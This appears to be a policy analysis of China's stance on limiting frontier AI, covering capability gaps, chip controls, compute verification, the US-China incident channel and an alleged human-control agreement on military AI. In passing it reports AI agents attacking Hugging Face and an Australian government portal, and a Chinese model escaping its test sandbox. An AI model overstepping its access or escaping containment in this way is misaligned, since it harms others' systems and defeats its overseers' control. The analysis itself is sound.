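China's place in the AI race affects which limits would suit it. Estimates of that place differ because they measure different things. AISI tested two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including software engineering and mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI compares countries on an index that combines many tests. Stanford University's annual AI Index, summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), compares the scores of the best models. President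 Trump gave his own estimate after meeting President Xi in Washington (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

| Estimate | China's distance behind the United States | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | Covers hacking skills only |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | An American government body; some of its tests are not public |
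| Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 | Counts from public release, and American labs may hold models back |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | 6 to 7 months, or 13 to 14 if China could not follow the United States | The larger figure rests on scarce evidence |
| Caixin Global, April 2026 | 2.7% | A gap in scores, which doesn't convert into months |
| Trump, September 2026 | At least a year, perhaps 18 months | No method given |

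Two models can have similar scores on a test even when one is far behind the other in time, because a test can't show which model is better if both get almost everything right. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest. But on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

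The measured gap depends on which tests are used. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about two months behind. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests in advance, estimated eight months. CAISI rates each model on a single scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek about 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

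AISI's estimate also needs care because it found GLM-5.2 comparable to American models from before April 2026, when two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. A joint test by the two institutes in July suggests that the next Chinese model, Kimi K3, didn't. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap might reach nine months by late November.

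American controls on chip exports are one reason for the gap. Leading American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, that this difference alone should put China about 13 months behind. IFP also estimates that Chinese labs recover about half of that time through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. ChinaTalk's author thinks following close behind has other advantages, such as training data that costs much less a few months later.

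A state that is behind can gain or lose from a limit, depending on its form. Suppose both countries agree never to train a model more capable than today's best American one. American companies would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could continue for about seven months until they caught up. China would give up nothing for most of that time. If both countries instead froze all training today, China would stay seven months behind, and its government could fairly call the agreement a way of preserving the American lead. Judging Chinese AI pledges by China's position on autonomous weapons is therefore too harsh for a shared ceiling, which China has reason to accept, and too lenient for a freeze.

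Analysts should also be wary of a Chinese offer to slow down if America does. A ChinaTalk article argues that Chinese labs would slow anyway, since they'd have fewer new American models to learn from. If so, the offer would require little of China beyond what would happen without it. The argument is uncertain because estimates of how much China gains from following America vary a good deal. It also doesn't imply that Chinese labs would stop.

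Chip shortages create a similar problem. If Chinese companies can't get enough chips for a very large training run, a promise not to attempt one would barely constrain them until their supply improves. Restraint will be easier to detect when chips become available, whether because Washington has relaxed its controls or because Chinese factories have caught up. The United States already allows some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 chips, under licence.

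Export controls on chips also give both sides something to trade, which the Geneva talks lack. TC260 lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as an AI safety risk. The Associated Press called the controls a "perennial sore point" for Beijing in *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (WFTV, 2026). China might accept a stricter limit on AI in exchange for chips. But China could use those chips to break the agreement, so Washington would probably want inspections first.

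### What outsiders can check

The stop command on a drone is software, so its owner can remove it the day after an inspection. A large training run is harder to hide because it uses so much electricity. The run described earlier, with 50,000 chips for sixty days, would draw roughly 70 megawatts, about as much as a town, if each chip and its cooling need 1.4 kilowatts.

A government might count computing power, as a new American export rule does. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, issued the rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting chips abroad (BIS, 2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or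 H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

This limit is low. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier example, 750 chips would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The rule also adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting its work between two buildings. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

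These checks have large gaps. Tom's Hardware, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, reports that restricted Nvidia chips were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom, a state-owned company. The rule also counts computing power but not how the customer uses it, so a company serving chatbot users may look much like one training a model. The American records don't cover Chinese-made chips inside China. Counting those would require Beijing's consent, as inspections of its chemical plants did.

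The difficulty of inspecting weapon software was a fair argument for banning only the use of autonomous weapons. With frontier AI, verification favours limits on development, because training leaves a larger trace than use. A finished model fits on a few hard drives, and its developer can use it internally without anyone outside noticing. Reading China's AI pledges by analogy with its position on weapons is too harsh if it assumes that China will always have a good practical reason to leave development out. If Beijing still insisted on limiting only the use of AI, that would be stronger evidence against its intentions than the same position was in Geneva.

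### Consensus talks and two-party talks

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so China can support a treaty while Russia blocks it. In a two-party deal with Washington, China would have to accept or refuse by itself. Accepting would be better evidence of Chinese intentions than supporting a treaty in Geneva, and a reading based on the weapons case would be too harsh if it discounted both equally.

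So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue for November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would at least cover the stage before release, but it wouldn't limit anything.

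Bessent also said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after their talks included this. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The public evidence is therefore one government's account of what the other accepted. In two-party talks, neither state can hide its opposition behind a third state's veto, but the two can more easily leave an agreement vague.

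Beijing can also favour strict rules in these talks with little risk that they will be adopted, as long as Washington refuses limits. It could do the same in Geneva while Russia objected. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". China would face a real choice only if an American president offered a specific limit. Until then, a Chinese statement supporting limits deserves only slightly more weight in talks with Washington than in Geneva.

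ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that China also says the United Nations should play the main role in governing AI. That may reflect a sincere view that every country has a stake in the technology. But a broad forum would let China hide behind other states, so any willingness to agree on a limit with Washington alone would be worth noting.

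### What China already imposes on its companies

China's domestic rules for AI companies have no equivalent for autonomous weapons, where the state supervises its own army out of public view. Under rules in force since 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage anyone to subvert the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should not answer.

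These rules take up companies' staff and time and limit their choice of training data. They can also reduce sales abroad. In an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI listed censorship among the shortcomings that might pose risks to companies building on them. The total burden is difficult to estimate, but Beijing has accepted worse products in return for political control. It also seems to punish violations. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI in 2026 for breaking rules on labelling AI-made content. The report appeared on a small news site and needs checking against the regulator's own notices.

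The domestic rules show that the government can make its AI companies accept limits before they release a product. In this respect, judging China's AI pledges by its position on weapons is too harsh, because China would not have to build a system of control from nothing to carry out an international promise.

Most of the rules aim to protect the party and public order, and a model can satisfy them however capable it is. A chatbot that won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests may still be good at breaking into networks. The Decoder reported that the joint British and American test found Kimi K3's safeguards did not block hacking work at all. The 2023 rules also exempt research, development and internal use if the company doesn't offer the service to the public in China. This is nearly the same line Beijing drew in Geneva, which supports the weapons reading.

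Newer rules come closer to addressing the dangers that worry AI researchers. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than chatbots. Developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China is also drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, and Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the world's first. If the standard includes tests and penalties, Chinese companies will have a legal duty to keep their agents under human control, a duty China's army has not publicly accepted for its weapons.

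Even a strong standard would regulate how agents behave, and companies could keep making them more capable. TC260's framework makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. To tell whether Beijing would limit capability, analysts should look for a rule that delays or forbids a training run on safety grounds at a company with the chips to carry it out.

### What stays the same

Both technologies have civilian uses that a limit might damage. Many businesses already depend on coding models, so China can make the argument about protecting civilian technology more convincingly for AI than for weapons.

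The rivalry between the United States and China is also the same. Trump said in September that America was ahead "by a lot" and intended to stay there. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called American proposals for a slowdown an attempt to curb China's AI. Each government can present the other's caution as a trick.

Definitions remain in dispute. After the September summit, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's statement used "AI". Terms such as "loss of control" and "frontier model" will be harder to settle, because their definitions determine which companies have to stop.

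Both sides also have specific reasons for distrust. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of harvesting its models' answers, including through 151 million exchanges in a campaign it attributed to Alibaba. Chinese officials saw Washington tighten its chip rules the same week the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

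## Read China's statements on frontier AI

Between September and November 2026, China's government answered American calls to slow AI down and agreed to hold talks with Washington on AI risks. By one American account, it also accepted a rule about military AI. The six questions that apply to the weapons pledge can be asked of each statement. The answers don't support a headline saying that China rejects restraint or one saying that China accepts it, though a journalist could write either from this record.

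### The reply to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Two days later a reporter in Beijing raised the subject, and the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He added that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive" development, according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

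The wording of the question affects how to read Guo's answer. According to Mint, relaying Bloomberg, the reporter also mentioned a concern that a Chinese advantage in AI could "pose grave danger" to the world. Xinhua left that part out, so its readers would think Guo had dismissed the case for a slowdown as fear-mongering. He may instead have been dismissing the claim that China is dangerous, or both.

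Guo did not say that Chinese companies would refuse to slow down, nor did he name any condition under which they would slow down. His reply did not address any stage in the life of an AI model, from research to release. Because he gave it at a press conference, it is good evidence of China's position that day but of little else.

The reply is still informative because it departs from the pattern in Geneva, where China praised restraint in general but narrowed it in the details. A government that mainly wanted approval could have told reporters that it shared the companies' concern, but Guo did not. This is slight evidence against the idea that Beijing will endorse any restraint that sounds good and demands little.

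Supporting a slowdown may have been harder for China than it looks, though. According to Mint, some American technology leaders wanted both a slowdown and tighter curbs on Chinese AI developers, so a Chinese official who welcomed the slowdown might have seemed to accept the curbs. A diplomat could separate the two by asking Beijing what it thinks of a slowdown without new chip controls.

A Global Times editorial suggests that the hostility was mostly about exclusion. It argued that cutting China out of AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control" in global AI development. The argument depends on loss of control being a real danger, although the newspaper used it to attack American barriers. President Trump was more dismissive that week, calling the idea of AI taking over "a hoax". No Chinese official quoted in these reports called it that.

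Guo's closing words, that AI should develop "for good and for all", also advertise a Chinese project. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai under the slogan "AI for All". It began with 29 members and soon had 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Most members are developing countries that want access to AI, and few have companies training frontier models. China could win their approval by promising to share the technology, and might lose some of it by promising to slow the technology down. If Beijing proposed limits on training through this organisation, they would not bind the American companies that are ahead. An analyst would have to ask whether China meant to keep the limits itself or only wanted other members to endorse them.

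### The incident channel and the dialogue

Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House and China's State Council published nearly identical sentences, which the ChinaTechNews.com article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. In the American version, the countries "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese version, they agreed "on the establishment of" the dialogue and would meet "in November 2026". News reports repeated the difference in dates. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) used the American "by", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used the Chinese "in".

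The matching texts make this the best-documented agreement between the two countries on frontier AI. But both governments promised only to talk, not to refrain from any research, training, release or use, so any headline calling it a deal to limit AI is wrong.

The governments differed more openly over "super intelligence", the name that the White House said both leaders had agreed on. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry then said it "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. That statement stops short of adopting the term. The White House had reported an agreement that Beijing described in weaker terms, which is a reason for caution when an American official reports another one.

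Mint's article also includes AI-generated answers to readers' questions. According to one, both leaders agreed that AI development should remain under human control, but the official texts Mint quotes don't support this. Xi said something similar in his own remarks at the White House, and the software apparently presented those remarks as a joint commitment.

#### Which incidents would count

A channel for incidents is useful only if both sides recognise an incident when it happens. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an incident (he suggested a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI, or a market crash) and "who sits at each end". The published sentences do not define an incident or specify who would be at each end of the channel.

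If the channel covers only harm that passes directly between the United States and China, none of the known cases of 2026 would have required a call. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but both companies are American. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had broken into an Australian government data portal, which concerns Australia more than China. The Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped its sandbox in a British laboratory.

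One dispute is directly between the two countries. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting its models' answers on a huge scale. Washington might well describe that as a stolen model, while Beijing would probably call it a commercial quarrel. So the narrow definition leaves out the accidents that worry safety researchers, and a wide one brings in accusations that China has strong reasons to reject.

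The strongest argument for the channel is that it could prevent retaliation for an AI attack that neither government ordered. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* passage quoted in the same article, researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents from one country getting into the other's sensitive infrastructure. Neither government currently has a clear way to assure the other that it did not order such an attack. A quick, believable message could help prevent retaliation even if neither side limits its models.

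#### What the channel would cost China

A channel for reporting AI accidents takes only a few officials and a telephone line to set up, but using it honestly is harder. A government that reports an accident tells its rival that one of its own companies lost control of a model, and perhaps what the model could do. The first Chinese report about a Chinese model would therefore be much better evidence of Beijing's intentions than the agreement to create the channel.

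Military hotlines give some reason for caution. Although a hotline existed, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. CBS News reported that at the September 2026 summit the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which suggests that both thought the existing arrangements needed improvement.

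It is also unclear whether the idea came from China. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. China may have suggested it privately, but the public order of events is consistent with China accepting an American proposal. Accepting a rival's proposal is slightly better evidence than making one's own, since the rival chose the terms.

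#### The dialogue's first rounds

Even the number of meetings so far is unclear. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held trade talks in New York. The last sentence of China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) says the teams also discussed AI. The texts published five days later refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that New York was the first. But on 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

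Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry doesn't run the dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, says that He and Bessent chaired the September round and that officials were preparing the next one, set for 27 November, through the trade talks. That could help if the two sides want to exchange limits on AI for chips, because the same officials handle both. But trade officials don't supervise AI laboratories, and an agreement on testing models would need the Chinese regulators who do.

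United Daily News also describes the channel as one for "major" incidents. Neither government used that word in its published sentences. If the word comes from the negotiators, the channel is narrower than it first appeared. If a reporter added it, later accounts may repeat it as if it were part of the deal.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that in the next round he wanted the two sides to compare ways of evaluating advanced models before release, discuss preserving human control, and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel agreed in September was working.

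The readouts of the round set for 27 November are worth checking against that list. A shared definition of an incident or the names of the offices that answer the calls would be a real result. An exchange of testing methods would be useful too, though it wouldn't limit training. If both readouts contain only the words "candid" and "constructive" and the date of another meeting, the round produced nothing an outsider can use.

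China's public description of its dialogue with the US does not mention limits. On 28 September it called the dialogue an "important pathway", and The Express Tribune's headline gives its purpose as "advancing AI" (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

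### Human control at the Shenzhen summit

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Two claims from the meeting are easy to confuse. The first is Xi's own sentence about keeping AI under human control, which China published. The second is an agreement about military AI, which an American minister described the next day.

According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen their communication to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua attributed this statement to Xi alone. A few paragraphs earlier, it reported that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Xinhua uses "agreed" to report agreements, and it did not use the word for human control.

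Xi's sentence is also a recommendation to both countries. It doesn't give a test for human control, say which kinds of system it covers or mention the military. He had put it slightly differently at the White House in September, saying the two countries should ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control", according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). "Development" could refer to laboratory work, but it more likely means the general progress of the technology, which is how Chinese officials commonly use *fazhan*. A reader would need to check the Chinese text before quoting the remark as a Chinese commitment on training.

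Almost any government would say that people should control AI, so the sentence is hardly evidence of restraint. Beijing also had a reason to sound agreeable that week, because the United States had just tightened its chip rules. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop a "spiral" of export controls (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

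#### Bessent's account of the military agreement

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both presidents had agreed on a rule for military AI. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he stated the rule in two different ways. In one answer he said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and in another he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

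These sentences would allow very different weapons. Suppose a commander orders 200 drones to destroy the vehicles in a valley, and the drones then choose which vehicles to hit. A person launched the operation, so the drones satisfy Bessent's second sentence. Whether they satisfy the first depends on whether choosing each vehicle counts as a military decision. If it does, a person must take part in 200 decisions, and the drones lose most of their advantage.

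Under the second sentence, China could keep every programme that its state television and manufacturers have advertised, because a person orders the attack in all of them. The United States could keep its own programmes too. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also asks whether a person must approve each strike or only the whole operation, and notes that the American administration had not answered. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments still have to settle which actions are "major", and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

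Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends. A person would still press the button, but the rule would no longer serve its purpose, which is one reason the missing definitions matter. China's army wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its enemies, so it is creating this pressure for itself.

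The agreement's weakest point is its form. As VOA reported, no written statement from the meeting contains it, and Xinhua's account does not mention military AI. Bessent presented it as one of the main achievements of the president's trip, so he had an interest in describing it generously, though he may have heard exactly what he reported. The understanding that Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. The 2026 version is broader and much less certain. A reporter could find out more by asking the Chinese foreign ministry whether it confirms Bessent's account, and in what words.

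### The safety framework's warning

While Guo was complaining about fear-mongering, another part of the Chinese government was warning about loss of control. According to Mint, again relaying Bloomberg, the cyberspace regulator's updated safety framework stresses the need to monitor whether AI could advance beyond human expectations and control. It also warns that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to carry out at scale. The document appears to be version 3.0 of TC260's framework.

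The wording recalls the evolution condition in China's weapons definition. In Geneva, that condition narrowed the ban, but the framework treats evolution as a sign of danger by itself. A developer can start monitoring a model without first showing that it is also lethal, indiscriminate and impossible to stop. This is a better use of the idea, and officials drafting a pledge on frontier AI could copy it.

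But monitoring is a modest request. Suppose a company notices halfway through training that its model can do things nobody predicted. Under voluntary guidance, it has no legal duty to stop and may continue the run while it writes up the finding. A stronger rule would specify what the company must do next, such as pause the run, tell the regulator and wait for permission.

The framework is more credible than a speech abroad because TC260 wrote it mainly for Chinese companies. The concern also predates the American quarrel of September 2026. The first version, published in September 2024, already listed the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. But China also published earlier versions in English, so part of the purpose may have been to present China to foreigners as a responsible regulator.

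A third voluntary text shows that the worry is lasting, which a reader could have guessed from the second. If the regulator moved the sentence on control into a mandatory standard, that would be much stronger evidence, because Chinese companies would have to spend money to comply.

### What a scientist's signature is worth

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included two well-known Chinese scientists. Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu, founded an AI research institute at Tsinghua.

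The statement goes further than anything China's government proposed in Geneva. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence, which several companies say they want to build. The summary "Chinese experts back a ban on superintelligence" would be accurate, but it would become wrong if a later writer shortened "Chinese experts" to "China", just as writers in 2018 shortened "a ban on use" to "a ban".

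A signature on the statement doesn't commit a state, because the signatory has no power to bind it. Yao can't order a Chinese company to stop a training run, and Beijing wouldn't break a promise by letting one go ahead. Americans signed the statement too, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and nobody treats his signature as a commitment by the United States. Holding public office doesn't by itself give someone the power to bind a state. VOA reported that in November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, although US government policy is close to the opposite.

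The comparison isn't perfect, because Chinese academics risk more than American ones when they contradict the state. Tsinghua is a public university under party leadership, and its deans don't sign foreign petitions on sensitive subjects without thinking about the reaction. Their signatures suggest that Beijing tolerates the view. But Beijing gives up little by tolerating it and can even benefit, since foreigners may mistake this for a promise the government never made.

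A signatory's official post helps show how much weight the signature deserves. A university dean influences policy mainly through advice. Xue Lan, another Tsinghua professor, has chaired an expert committee on AI governance under the science ministry, and he signed a separate statement in Beijing in March 2024 that proposed "red lines" for AI. His signature is better evidence of what officials hear in private. A serving vice-minister's would be better still, but a ministry would be unlikely to let one sign an outside petition unless it had decided to send a signal. An analyst can check what post each person held on the day of signing, and whether they signed as an individual or for an institution. The best sign of influence would be a later government document that adopted the statement's wording.

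The word "superintelligence" also needs checking, because it now has two meanings. In the 2025 statement, it means an AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. Since 2026, American officials have used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. A Chinese scientist who supports banning superintelligence in the 2025 sense has not thereby supported banning AI in general, but a translator or headline writer could easily confuse the two.

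### The answers side by side

| Statement | Form | Stages of an AI model that it limits | What it leaves undefined | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' statement, October 2025 | Individual signatures | Development, if a government adopted it | How to measure scientific agreement | Nothing, since the state did not sign |
| Foreign ministry's reply, 14 September 2026 | Spoken answer | None | Which claims are "fear-mongering" | Nothing |
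| Safety framework, 2026 | Voluntary guidance | None strictly, but it gives advice on development | What a company must do when a model exceeds expectations | Little |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | Matching texts from both governments | None | What counts as an incident, and who answers | Little to set up, more to use honestly |
| Xi on human control, 19 November 2026 | China's own account of the meeting | None | Human control | Nothing |
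| Military agreement, as Bessent described it on 20 November 2026 | One government's account | Military use only | "Involved" and "major" | Little on the looser wording, a lot on the stricter one |

The two rows that touch on development have the weakest legal force. The best-documented row, the one on the channel, limits nothing.

None of the official statements in the table includes an offer to cap or pause the training of AI models, even a conditional one. China did make a proposal on autonomous weapons, and the analyst's task was to find out how little it covered. With frontier AI, the more likely error is to mistake a government's expression of concern for a pledge.

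China hasn't offered a limit, but that isn't evidence of bad faith either, because Washington hasn't offered one. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", AFP reported. His remark is weak evidence of Beijing's position, but it shows that Chinese officials had no American limit to accept or refuse.

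Chinese companies have not pledged to limit AI either. Mint reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not argued for slowing down as a safety measure. If Beijing proposed a cap, it would therefore be overruling its companies, or at least surprising them, and analysts should give it credit for that.

### Two invented pledges

China may still offer to limit frontier AI, and such offers could differ widely. For example, a Chinese spokesman might announce, "We will not deploy AI beyond human control." Or Beijing might propose that neither country start a training run above 10²⁷ operations, and that each let the other's inspectors into a list of data centres. The first offer would probably get more favourable press coverage.

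| Question | "We will not deploy AI beyond human control" | No training run above 10²⁷ operations, with inspections, if the United States does the same |
|---|---|---|
| Which activities does it cover? | Deployment, which may not include tests and use inside the company | Training, but not the use of finished models |
| Does any system fit the definition? | None that its maker would admit to | Any run above the line, whatever its purpose |
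| What would China give up? | Almost nothing | Secrecy at its data centres now, and very large runs once it has the chips |
| What conduct would test it? | Whether a regulator ever stops a release | Whether China lists its largest sites and admits inspectors on time |
| Which earlier commitment does it resemble? | The 2018 call to ban the use of certain weapons | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
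| Does it suit frontier AI? | Poorly, since accidents have begun in tests | Better, since large runs are hard to hide |

#### The promise about human control

The first pledge's one real merit is that, like China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, it doesn't depend on what America does. But it relies on a definition built on loss of control, and any such definition is weak because every company can point to an off switch. It also leaves out tests like the one that led to the July attack on Hugging Face.

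Beijing could make the pledge much stronger by defining its terms. If China's planned standard for AI agents included a test of whether people can interrupt them, the spokesman could add that an agent that fails this test is "beyond human control", and that "deploy" includes use inside the company that develops it. Foreign laboratories could then run the same test on Chinese models whose weights are public, and a Chinese company might have to delay a product that failed.

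#### The promise about training runs

At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take 500,000 chips sixty days, or 100,000 chips about 290 days. The 500,000 chips would draw roughly 700 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. The 750 chips that the new American export rule allows in a data centre serving Chinese companies would take about a century.

Companies rarely disclose how many operations they use to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate the figure from chips, time and spending. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, half the threshold of 10²⁷. Epoch also found that the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, somebody would have crossed the threshold by early 2026. Epoch estimated that DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations,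 roughly 1/300 of the threshold. Chinese developers have probably used much more since then. These figures are old, so anyone judging a real offer should use the newest ones available.

On these estimates the ceiling would stop American companies first, so a state in China's position with no interest in restraint might well accept the deal. If 40% of such states would, the analyst who began at 30% should move to 49%. Once China had enough chips to attempt a run that large, fewer unrestrained states would agree, perhaps 10%, and signing would raise the estimate from 30% to 79%. The pledge and the figures are invented, but the difference between the two results is a reason to ask how many chips China has when it signs.

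The inspections may affect Beijing immediately. Foreign officials would enter sites that serve Chinese companies and perhaps the army. China already admits inspectors to chemical plants, but those plants don't hold a company's most valuable software.

The second pledge also has gaps. "Start" leaves out a run that began the day before the pledge takes effect. A company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁶ operations and then use as many again to improve it, unless the text counts both. California's 2025 law on frontier AI adds later fine-tuning to the original run, and negotiators could borrow that rule. "Listed" is also weak, because the invented pledge has no clause like the chemical convention's for inspecting undeclared sites. The list would also have to include data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere that Chinese companies rent from owners who belong to neither side.

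Finally, an offer deserves less weight than a signed agreement, because China might make it expecting Washington to refuse. The American government could find out how serious the offer was by accepting it in principle and asking for the list of data centres.
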